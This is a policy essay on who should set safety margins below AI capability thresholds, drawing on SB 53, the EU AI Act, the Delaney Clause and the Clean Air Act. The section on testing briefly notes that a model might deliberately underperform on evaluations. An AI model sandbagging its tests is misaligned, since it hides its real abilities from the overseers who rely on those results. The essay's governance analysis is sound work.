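# Who should set the safety margin below AI capability thresholds: legislatures, regulators, standards bodies or developers

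## What a capability margin is and which decisions someone has to make about it

Some laws and company policies on artificial intelligence attach extra duties to a model once tests show that it can do something dangerous, such as helping a person with little training make a biological weapon. The duties might be tighter security around the model or stronger safeguards before release. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which these duties apply. Tests often miss part of what a model can do, so a rule can make the duties apply early, at a level below the threshold. The gap between that level and the threshold is the capability margin, and its size is the margin width.

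Someone has to choose the width of the margin. This could be the legislature that writes the law, a regulator acting under it, a body that writes technical standards or codes, or the model's developer. A law can also split the choice among them.

### Thresholds and the tests behind them

Capability thresholds began as company policy. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung noted in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks built around them, but that regulators had not yet followed. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, a developer usually describes a dangerous level of ability, runs tests, and compares the results with the description.

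Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds from compute thresholds and risk thresholds. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anyone with the records can check that number, but it is a poor guide to danger, so they would use it only as a first filter. A risk threshold limits how much more likely a given harm may become. That is closest to what the public cares about, but nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably. Capability is a better guide to danger than compute and easier to estimate than risk, and Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. The numbers in today's statutes, however, are mostly compute thresholds.

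Most companies define their thresholds in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks covers a model that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Google DeepMind's equivalent depends on whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale". In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues point out that a model could meet the first threshold and not the second. They also find that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. A margin can be a number only if the threshold is one, so someone first has to turn the written definition into a test score.

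The score then depends on how hard the testers try to draw out what the model can do. This work is called elicitation, and it can involve prompting, tools, extra computation or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes current practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), such as keeping versions of a model with fewer safety restrictions, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will otherwise look less able than it is. An elicitation gain is the rise in the same model's measured capability from better elicitation.

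Someone has to judge how much effort is enough. The Forum recommends matching what realistic attackers could manage with their resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks on this point because its framework listed sensible techniques, but the company had not tied them to the effort an attacker might make.

A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that completes a task can do it, but a failure shows only that this attempt failed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that no principled method exists for telling whether a better attempt would succeed. In one case it cites, new software around an unchanged model raised its success rate on a class of security flaws from 5% to 71%. A model might also underperform on purpose. Statistical error bars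 do not account for either problem, since they describe how much the score would vary if the same testers repeated the same test.

### The margin as a formula

Write T for the threshold and s for the measured score. A margin can be a fixed distance m, in which case duties apply when

s ≥ T − m.

Or it can be a factor k, in which case duties apply when

s × k ≥ T, which is the same as s ≥ T / k.

With m = 0 or k = 1 there is no margin.

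Suppose the threshold is the ability to complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and testers measure a model at 16 hours. With k = 2, duties start at 20 hours, so they do not apply to this model. Some months later, better tools triple its score to 48 hours, which puts it past the threshold before its developer has had any duties. With a wider margin of k = 3, duties would have started at 13.3 hours and applied from the model's first test.

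More generally, let g be the factor by which later elicitation will raise s. The model ends up at s × g, and the rule misses it if s × k is below T but s × g is not. This cannot happen if k is at least as large as g. Choosing the margin's width therefore means, in effect, predicting the largest gain that later elicitation will produce.

A wide margin can impose duties on developers whose models never reach the threshold. Suppose k = 3 and testers measure a second model at 15 hours, but it later improves by a factor of only 1.5. It ends at 22.5 hours, little more than half the threshold, yet its developer has carried the duties throughout. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to include too many models, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running extra tests. That reasoning is sound when a false alarm leads only to another test, but weaker when it delays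 a release or triggers an expensive security programme.

For a single fixed threshold, the two formulas are interchangeable. If T is 40 hours, a factor of k = 2 and a fixed distance of m = 20 hours both start the duties at 20 hours. They give different results when the threshold changes. If T rises to 80 hours, the factor starts the duties at 40 hours and the fixed distance starts them at 60. If one body controls T and another controls the margin, the first can weaken the protection by raising T, without changing the number the second set.

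The choice of formula also depends on the scale. *CRAB-H* (2026), a proposal for certifying healthcare robots, warns that subtraction makes sense only on a scale where equal steps mean equal amounts, and the same is true here. Subtraction therefore works for hours but not for ratings such as "low", "medium" and "high", where a margin would have to be a plain rule, for example that duties begin one level early. Multiplying or dividing by a factor also requires a true zero, and it can give impossible results on percentage scores, since tripling 40% gives 120%. *CRAB-H* also warns that arithmetic on scores can lead people to offset a bad result in one area with a good one in another. Each threshold needs its own margin so that a weak score in biology doesn't excuse a higher one in cyberattacks.

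### What the margin is supposed to cover

A margin may cover ability that was already present when the testers missed it. It may also cover improvement after the test, from new tools, further training or a successor model. In the 40-hour example, the testers fell short if attackers already had the better tools on the day of the test, but not if the tools were built later. The number could be the same in both cases, but better testing shrinks the first gap and does little for the second, which depends on how soon someone tests again.

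*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) similarly distinguishes between testing existing models and forecasting future ones. For existing models, the developer has to assume that its elicitation was adequate. That assumption may be defensible for human misuse, since testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. For a model that might cause harm on its own, testers would need to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that they have.

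For future models, developers look for a precursor, an easier ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart report that the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies explicitly relied on such a "safety buffer", and they describe two ways it can fail. The gap between the two abilities may be shorter than the interval between tests, which a wider margin or more frequent testing would fix. Or the two abilities may arrive together, in which case even a wide margin would give no warning. Barnett and Thiergart's argument is conceptual, and they don't estimate how often either failure would occur, but it does imply that a margin protects against only some surprises.

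The practices that the Frontier Model Forum lists include leaving "buffer room for technique improvement" and treating a test result as valid for a limited time. These two are partial substitutes, because the margin can be narrower if results expire after three months than if they last two years.

### Five decisions inside one

"Setting the margin" covers at least five decisions, and a law can give them to different bodies.

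| Decision | What it would settle in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Whether a margin is required | Whether duties may wait until 40 hours or must start earlier |
| What it is for | Whether it covers only what today's best tools would reveal, or also a year of better tools |
| How its width is worked out | For instance, by taking the largest gain that testers recorded on earlier models over twelve months |
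| The number itself | k = 3 |
| When it is revised | For instance, every six months, or as soon as someone records a gain above 3 |

The first two decisions are largely judgements about how much danger to accept and who should bear it. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to make this kind of judgement, defining acceptable risk, but that does not mean regulators are best placed to work out k. If the third decision sets a strict enough method and the data are public, the fourth is only a matter of calculating the number. A body that controls the last decision can leave a bad number in place for years, regardless of who chose it.

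Existing proposals divide the work along these lines, although they concern thresholds and testing in general. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests and that outside experts review them. Applied to a margin, this would constrain the developer's method but let the developer choose the number. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum threshold, measured in a shared way, with any company free to set a stricter one. Their work also shows that it may be possible to set a number in some fields sooner than in others. They were able to build a rough quantitative model for cyberattacks from illustrative estimates, but they judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any figure.

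### The four possible deciders and how their decisions bind

A legislature sets the number by statute, and that number binds every developer in scope until the legislature amends it. California's SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, and reserves the heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

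A regulator decides by rulemaking, the procedure by which an agency adopts rules under a statute. The rules bind everyone in scope, but the agency can act only within the power the legislature granted. New York's RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can amend the Act's thresholds without new legislation, as Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. It can also designate individual models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on their capabilities, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*.

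Standards bodies and the bodies that write codes of practice bind developers less directly. A code of practice sets out one accepted way to comply with a law. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written to support a law, and the authorities presume that a developer who follows it has complied. A developer may depart from either if it can show that it complies with the law in another way.

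A developer makes these decisions by publishing a framework. Without a law behind it, the framework is a promise the company can drop. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses its own capability thresholds, and to comply with it. The developer can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Illinois has adopted the same design and added yearly outside audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the text the governor signed, requires the auditor to report on whether the developer complied, but not on whether it chose sensible thresholds.

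No law now in force states a numerical capability margin. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), leaves capability thresholds to developers and doesn't mention a margin. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027 (the Illinois date is from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin but gives no figure. No legislature has yet set the number or clearly given anyone else the power to set it, so much of the evidence about who should do so has to come from compute thresholds and from other fields.

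### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about speed. LawAI notes in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that passing a statute is generally harder and takes more resources than agency rulemaking. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, the Foundation for American Innovation praises a federal bill for keeping today's technical standards out of the statute, arguing that they will soon be wrong. This argument against a statutory margin is stronger if elicitation gains change quickly and if the other bodies would actually revise the margin faster than a legislature.

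According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), SB 53 lets developers design their own practices and has government check the results because developers hold much of the relevant expertise. But developers also bear the expense of every hour of margin, which gives them an incentive to keep it small. In November 2026, California's government recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

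Constitutional and administrative law also limit how much power a legislature may delegate to another body to fill in or change part of a statute, which bodies may receive that power, and how much guidance the legislature must give them. Practice so far has not tested those limits much. One US executive order let the director of the National Security Agency set the compute level for covered models, as Crowell & Moring report in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but that regime was voluntary.

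The last question is whether anyone will correct a margin that turns out to be wrong. Developers are likely to notice and complain if a margin is too wide, but one that is too narrow may go unnoticed until a later test or an accident. Some drafters set a date for reconsideration. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal regulation, would have the whole scheme lapse after nine years unless Congress renews it. SB 53 instead requires a state department to recommend updates every year from 2027, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. That review does not cover the capability thresholds that developers set for themselves.

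## The case for writing the number into statute

A narrow margin misses some dangerous models, while a wide one burdens developers of some models that never become dangerous. Better data can show how often each mistake happens, but not how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger. That is a choice about acceptable risk, and the democratic case for a statute is that elected representatives should make it in public and answer for it to voters. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations used the same argument when they objected to letting the state's Attorney General change the scope of SB 53, appealing to "the Legislature's authority over major policy decisions", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

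However, legislators sometimes vote for a number without judging whether it is right. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations comes from a 2023 executive order, which set it before any model on the market had crossed it. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the figure. New York and Illinois have since adopted it, and New York dropped two provisions in March 2026 to match California's wording. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 included a finding that 10^26 captured the current frontier and only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars, but the number does not appear in the enacted law's findings.

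A number lasts longer in a statute than in an executive order. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which ended the federal threshold. California's threshold is in a statute, so it stays until the state legislature changes it or federal law overrides it. An agency's rule falls in between, because a new administration can repeal it but has to go through rulemaking again. A statutory number also avoids some lawsuits. A company can ask a court to strike down an agency's number on the grounds that the agency exceeded its powers or explained itself badly. Neither argument works against a number that the legislature wrote, though a company can still challenge that number on constitutional grounds.

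It is less clear that a statute resists lobbying. Companies have fewer chances to press for changes after the vote, but they can lobby before it, and the statute then protects whatever they win. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed changes that SB 53's author had made "to address opposition concerns". They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the independent audits.

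The remaining arguments are certainty for developers and cheap enforcement, and they apply better to compute than to capability. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology, which advises on new definitions, to prefer ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify (AGORA reproduces the text). A compute threshold does well on all three criteria. A capability score fails the "before training" criterion, because nobody knows a model's score before the model exists, and is weak on verification, because the score depends on elicitation. A statute that fixed the margin at k = 3 would settle the width of the margin but leave the score open to dispute. To settle both, the legislature would also have to fix the test, and tests go out of date quickly.

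### When an exact number pays for itself

Lawyers describe this as a choice between rules and standards. Winter and Bullock's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* cites the philosopher Frederick Schauer's comparison of a speed limit of 55 with an instruction to drive safely. Some driving above 55 is safe and some below it is dangerous, but drivers and police can apply the limit easily and consistently.

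In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers work out the content of a rule in advance, while a court or official works out the content of a standard afterwards, case by case. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time someone has to follow or apply it. Rules therefore save work overall when similar cases come up often.

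A simple inequality captures the point. Let F be the extra cost of working out a number in advance, and n the number of times people apply it before it goes out of date. Let a be what each application saves in advice, testing and disputes, and e the average harm per application because the number fits some cases badly. The number pays for itself when

n × (a − e) > F.

Suppose that F is $6 million, a is $200,000 and e is $50,000. The number then pays for itself only after 40 applications, which takes two years at 20 model assessments a year. If elicitation gains change substantially every year, the number will be out of date before then.

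The number of applications will probably rise. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But e also rises as a number ages, so more applications strengthen the case for a statutory margin only if someone keeps the margin up to date. Kaplow's economic argument also doesn't establish who should write the rule, because a regulator's number is just as exact as a legislature's.

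In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Colin Diver asked how exact a rule should be, using the retirement of airline pilots as an example. A rule can ground every pilot at 60, ground any pilot who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident, or combine age, eyesight, blood pressure, experience and other measurements in a detailed scheme. The age limit is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds some healthy pilots and misses some unhealthy ones. The test of unreasonable risk states the real aim, but its meaning is unclear. The detailed scheme may fit the aim better than the age limit, but it requires much more measurement. A statute on capability margins can likewise set k = 3, require "an adequate margin", or set out a formula.

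### Why California removed the Attorney General's power

California considered letting a regulator control SB 53's scope and decided against it. The numbers in question were compute and revenue thresholds, but the arguments would also apply to a safety margin.

The July 2025 bill would have used the 10^26 figure to define a "large developer" until 1 January 2027. After that, the Attorney General could have replaced the definition by regulation, and the original would have stayed in force if no regulation was issued. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that a new definition could have been based on model capabilities. This provision was the closest California came to letting a regulator set a capability threshold.

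In using this power, the Attorney General would have had to consult academics, industry and the open-source community, and to consider thresholds used elsewhere. Only the legislature, by passing another law, could have extended the definition to smaller developers or those well behind the frontier. The bill's sponsors stressed this restriction in a letter quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the floor vote. They also relied on the governor's expert working group, which had advised lawmakers to provide ways to update the numbers and replace the metrics.

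The trade associations agreed that the law needed to adapt, and had warned that a compute figure could soon be obsolete. But they objected to giving the Attorney General, who they thought lacked subject expertise, "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who was covered. They added that permission to make rules every year did not guarantee that anyone would make them, and that a yearly review by a legislative committee might give more assurance.

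The bill still gave the Attorney General rulemaking power on 2 September. Three days later, a new version removed that power and had the Department of Technology advise the legislature instead (California Legislature, 2025). In its September analysis, the committee lists the change among the concessions to opponents but does not say who asked for it. The trade associations' letter most likely prompted it. In their next letter, as quoted by the committee, the associations still attack the revenue threshold but no longer mention the Attorney General's rulemaking.

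The associations' word "unfettered" was an exaggeration, given the limits in the bill. Their point about expertise has some support in the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025). The Justice Department expected to need about $2 million a year for the whole bill, including eight attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, though the estimate has no separate figure for rulemaking. The associations were also right that the bill said the Attorney General "may" adopt regulations. But the enacted law doesn't guarantee an update either, because the legislature can ignore the department's advice. California's decision shows that a regulator's power over scope can be a political liability, but not that fixed numbers work better.

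### How fixed numbers drift from their purpose

The main objection to a statutory number is that it stays fixed while the world changes. Winter and Bullock call the result governance misspecification. Lawmakers often can't write their real aim into a rule, so they use a proxy that is easier to define or measure. The rule fails when the proxy stops tracking the aim, and may then cover things it shouldn't, miss things it should cover, or both.

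Compute thresholds are likely to miss dangerous models as developers find ways to get the same ability from less computation, and to cover more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. Winter and Bullock report that the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, point out that SB 53's threshold left out DeepSeek's latest models at the time, although US government tests had found them much easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models.

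The closest historical parallel Winter and Bullock give is the American limit on exporting supercomputers, which was 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991. The Clinton administration raised it six times, including three times in 2000, until it reached 85,000 million. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines could work, but the government kept the measure until 2006.

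This example counts against a statutory number, because Congress would have struggled to pass six amendments in that time. It also counts against relying on a regulator to update the number quickly, because the executive branch changed the number often and still kept the wrong measure for years.

Exact lines also encourage people to design around them. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to fit the rules and kept selling them there. The Commerce Department closed that loophole a year later. Similarly, a developer that knows a published capability margin triggers duties at a score of 13.3 hours has a reason to stop improving its elicitation at 13 hours.

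A capability threshold should go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, because it is closer to the danger that lawmakers care about. The safety margin is more likely to need revision, because a new elicitation technique can make it the wrong size within months. Winter and Bullock recommend that lawmakers state a rule's purpose in its text, require frequent reviews and let agencies make rapid updates. Letting agencies make those updates means giving up part of the case for a purely statutory number.

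### The Delaney Clause

American food law has long included a rigid safety rule whose effect depended on measurement. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Congress added a matching clause for colourings in 1960. Neither clause made an exception for tiny doses. The law also treated a pesticide residue as an additive if processing concentrated it above the limit for the raw crop.

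In the 1950s chemists typically measured residues in parts per million. By the 1980s they could often detect parts per billion or less, and animal tests had identified many more substances that cause cancer. The clause therefore came to cover traces that nobody could have detected in 1958, though its wording had not changed.

The agencies tried to allow negligible risks, and the courts stopped them. The FDA had approved two dyes after estimating the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for one and one in nine million for the other. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that such risks were trivial but ruled against the FDA because Congress had allowed no exception. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another appeals court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not permit four pesticides in processed food just because they posed very little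 risk.

The rule could make food less safe. A committee of the National Research Council argued in *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) that the rule kept newer pesticides off the market while older and more dangerous ones stayed in use. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and had the Environmental Protection Agency apply a standard of "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" instead. The clause still covers other additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA relied on it to withdraw approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food, even though the agency says the mechanism by which the dye causes tumours in male rats does not occur in humans.

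Better elicitation could affect a statutory margin in a similar way. It raises the scores of unchanged models, so more of them cross a fixed line. If the line is in the wrong place, a regulator may see the problem but have no power to fix it. Congress took nine years after *Public Citizen* and four after *Les* to change the law for pesticides.

The parallel fails because finer chemistry found smaller amounts, which were usually less dangerous, while better elicitation finds more ability. A model whose result rises from 16 hours to 48 is more dangerous than its first test suggested. The Delaney Clause also set no numerical limit on doses. If Congress had set the limit at a lifetime risk of one in a million, both dyes would have passed, and finer detection would not have mattered. The history is a strong argument against a limit that depends on what can be detected, and against leaving no one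 able to make exceptions, but a much weaker one against a well-chosen number.

A fixed margin can also become too strict or too lax, whereas better detection could only extend the reach of the Delaney Clause. With the 40-hour threshold and a statutory k of 3, duties start at 13.3 hours. If testers improve so much that later elicitation raises scores by only a factor of 1.5, duties could safely start at 26.7 hours, and the law is too strict. If a new technique multiplies scores by 5, a model that scored 12 hours at its first test reaches 60, and its developer had no duties before the technique arrived.

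### Formulas and relative tests

A legislature that wants to keep control without fixing a number can write a formula into the statute. It could set k equal to the largest elicitation gain that testers recorded on earlier models in the previous twelve months. The margin would then change with new test results, without an amendment or a new rule.

Developers would lose some certainty in exchange. Suppose the largest recorded gain is 3, so duties start at 13.3 hours, and a developer's model scores 11 hours. If someone then records a gain of 4 on a different model, duties will start at 10 hours and apply to the developer even though its own model hasn't changed. A notice period would give the developer time to prepare but delay the protection. The statute would also have to specify whose measurements count, on which models, and whether one exceptional result is enough. Otherwise, whoever decides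 those questions will control much of the margin.

The other option is a relative test, which compares a model with its competitors. Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk. The threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, and Maldonado wants American law to take the same approach so that the category stays small.

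A purely relative test could keep the category small by dropping models that are still dangerous. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become harmless when a competitor releases a better one. A relative test therefore suits a law about frontier models better than a law about a fixed level of danger, which is what a capability threshold describes.

A standard based on the "most advanced" models is also hard to plan around. A developer has to predict what its competitors will have released by the time it finishes training, and "most advanced" has no single meaning when one model leads in biology and another in cyberattacks. The EU's compute threshold restores some certainty, but it creates only a presumption, which a developer can rebut by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Most developers can tell from their own records whether the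 presumption applies, but one that wants to rebut it must still argue about test results.

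## The case for delegating the number to a regulator

An agency that controls the margin can change it without a vote in the legislature. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that "policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly" compared with AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Agencies are often slow too, and a contested rule can take years, but an agency can start work as soon as the evidence changes.

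An agency can also hire people who know the subject. Whoever chooses k has to judge whether a recorded gain came from a real advance in elicitation or from a careless first test, and few legislators could tell. California's trade associations had a point when they said the Attorney General lacked this expertise, but a legislature can give the job to a different office.

Much of the evidence on how wide a margin should be is confidential. A developer may know that its engineers tripled a model's score in the six months after release, but have little reason to publish that. Each developer also sees only its own models, whereas an agency could compare results across companies if a statute required all of them to report their elicitation gains. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. If each reported on four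 models a year, the agency would have 20 cases a year, which is a small sample but larger than the four each lab would have alone.

Agencies, unlike legislatures, also have to explain their numbers. An agency that adopts k = 3 has to say why it rejected 2 and 5. Anyone who later wants to change the number can start from those reasons.

The argument for a public body is partly about incentives. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, however sincere its leaders are. Amodei had compared METR's outside monitoring of Anthropic with bank supervision. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

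### Making a margin rule, step by step

Most US federal agencies make binding rules through notice and comment, a procedure set out in section 553 of title 5 of the US Code. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would use it for every regulation under the Act. No agency has yet made a rule on capability margins, but suppose a statute sets the threshold at 40 hours and requires an agency to add a margin wide enough to cover a year of improvements in elicitation.

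The agency starts by collecting data, say the twelve-month gains of 20 earlier models. Eighteen models improved by a factor of 2.5 or less, one by 3.1 and one by 6. A margin of k = 3.1 would have covered 19 of the 20 and would start duties at 12.9 hours, while k = 6 would have covered them all and would start duties at 6.7 hours. Unless the statute sets an acceptable number of misses, the agency has to decide that as well. If the rule is significant, the agency normally sends a draft, with an estimate of costs and benefits, to the White House's regulatory review office, which can ask for changes.

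Next the agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Courts expect it to release the technical data behind the proposal. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court objected to rules based on data known only to the agency. Releasing the data is awkward when they come from tests about biological weapons. Expressing the margin as a factor helps, because the agency can publish the 20 gains without describing the test tasks or naming the models. Developers may still complain that they can't check the figures without seeing where they came from, and a court might agree.

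Anyone can then comment, often for 30 to 60 days. A developer might write that the gain of 6 came from a poor first test and should not count. A safety group might reply that attackers will find techniques that no tester has tried. The agency doesn't have to accept either argument, but it must respond to significant comments.

The agency then publishes the final rule with its reasons. The number can differ from the proposal, but only if the public could have foreseen the change. An agency that proposed 3.1 and adopted 6 without warning would risk having to start again, so a careful one would ask for comments on the whole range from the outset. A rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. The FRONTIER Act would require 180 days for changes to its coverage thresholds.

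Finally, a developer can challenge the rule in court, where judges check whether the agency stayed within its powers, followed the procedure and reasoned properly. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a rule fails if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Judges don't choose k, and they usually defer most to agencies on predictions at the edge of scientific knowledge. But if the court strikes down the rule, developers may have no margin to observe until the agency writes another.

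To change k later, the agency must go through the same steps, except in emergencies, when it can skip the comment period if it shows good cause. It can reduce the need for new rulemakings by writing the calculation into the rule. For instance, the rule could set k at the level that would have covered 95% of the previous year's models and have the agency recalculate it every six months. The agency would then need a new rulemaking only to change the method.

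### The Clean Air Act's margin of safety

The closest precedent in American law is Section 109 of the Clean Air Act, which tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on common pollutants that are "requisite to protect the public health", while "allowing an adequate margin of safety". Congress required a margin and stated its purpose, but left the method and the number to the EPA. The Act also requires the EPA to review each limit every five years.

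The EPA's 1978 limit on lead illustrates how an agency can turn those words into a figure. The agency chose to protect young children, and took 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as the highest safe level for a child. To keep 99.5% of children below that, it calculated that the typical level had to be no more than 15. It estimated that food, water and other sources besides air already contributed 12, which left 3 for air. Each microgram of lead per cubic metre of air added about 2 to a child's blood level, so the limit was

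(15 − 12) / 2 = 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre.

The caution in this calculation comes from choices such as protecting 99.5% of children instead of 95%, none of which is labelled as the margin.

Lead producers challenged the limit in *Lead Industries Association v. EPA* (1980). They argued that the agency should have considered whether industry could afford the limit, that it could act only against effects that were clearly harmful, and that it had allowed for safety at too many points. The federal appeals court rejected all three arguments. It held that Congress wanted the margin to protect people from dangers that research had not yet identified, so the EPA did not have to wait for proof. The court also held that Congress had let the agency choose how to provide the margin, so the agency could build caution into several steps instead of adding a margin at the end.

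The ruling suggests that an AI statute can require an "adequate" margin and let an agency work out its width while the science is unsettled. But building caution into several steps makes the total margin harder to see. Suppose an agency makes three cautious assumptions when it converts test results into hours, and each raises the score by 50%. Together they raise it by a factor of about 3.4. If the agency then applies k = 3, the total margin is a factor of about 10, and duties under a 40-hour threshold start at roughly 4 hours of measured ability. The statute could avoid this by requiring the agency to state the whole margin as one number.

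The Supreme Court considered the question of cost in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), after the EPA tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles. Business groups argued that words like "adequate" and "requisite" allowed the EPA to consider the cost of compliance. The Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Scalia wrote that Congress would not have granted such an important power through such modest wording. The Court read "requisite" to mean sufficient to protect health but no stricter than necessary, and held that this gave the EPA enough guidance to satisfy the Constitution.

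An AI law that copied section 109 could therefore stop the regulator from considering the cost of false alarms, which is the main reason to keep a margin narrow. Under the Clean Air Act, states can consider costs later, when they decide which polluters must cut emissions and by how much. A capability margin has no obvious later stage for this, since crossing the line directly triggers the developer's duties. If legislators want the agency to weigh false alarms against missed dangers, they need to say so in the statute.

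The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. An agency that set a margin on that basis could justify a narrower one for a very useful model. That would be hard to defend if the margin is supposed to measure what the tests missed, because a model's usefulness doesn't affect what they missed.

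The EPA also had much better evidence than an AI regulator would have. It could draw on studies relating lead in the air to lead in children's blood. New software doesn't change how children respond to lead, but it can increase the capability people elicit from a model, so past elicitation gains are a weaker guide to the next one.

### The European Commission's power

The European Union has already delegated power over thresholds. Article 51(3) of the AI Act directs the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds for models with systemic risk when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission makes these amendments through delegated acts, which are binding measures that change or add to non-essential parts of an EU law.

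The power covers the presumption at 10^25 operations, and it also lets the Commission add to the benchmarks and indicators it uses to judge whether a model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission could perhaps name a test and set the qualifying score low enough to allow for ability that the test misses. However, the article doesn't mention elicitation or a margin, and its purpose is to keep up with the most advanced models. Setting a margin below a fixed level of danger would be a strained use of the power.

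Article 97 limits the power. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act, and then notify the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Either can block the act within three months or extend that period by another three, and either can revoke the power itself at any time. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

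This gives elected bodies more control than American rulemaking does, because they can block a new number without passing a law. It also adds three to six months to every change. The Commission does not appear to have used the power, since the threshold for the presumption is still the 10^25 operations that legislators wrote into the Act in 2024.

### Who could change the numbers in American laws and bills

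New York's RAISE Act comes closest to delegation among the state laws. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the basis of an agreed amendment, and in her signing memo she promised a new office to receive incident reports and promote safety, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the amendment became law in March 2026. The new office can make rules, but the statute sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, and a general power to carry out a law does not normally include the power to change its numbers.

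Illinois also sets the compute figure in its statute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups the Illinois law with California's and New York's as laws built around safety frameworks that developers publish.

The most detailed proposal for delegation in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would give rulemaking power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations and lets the Under Secretary raise it, along with the revenue and spending thresholds, so that they cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusion and the reasons for it.

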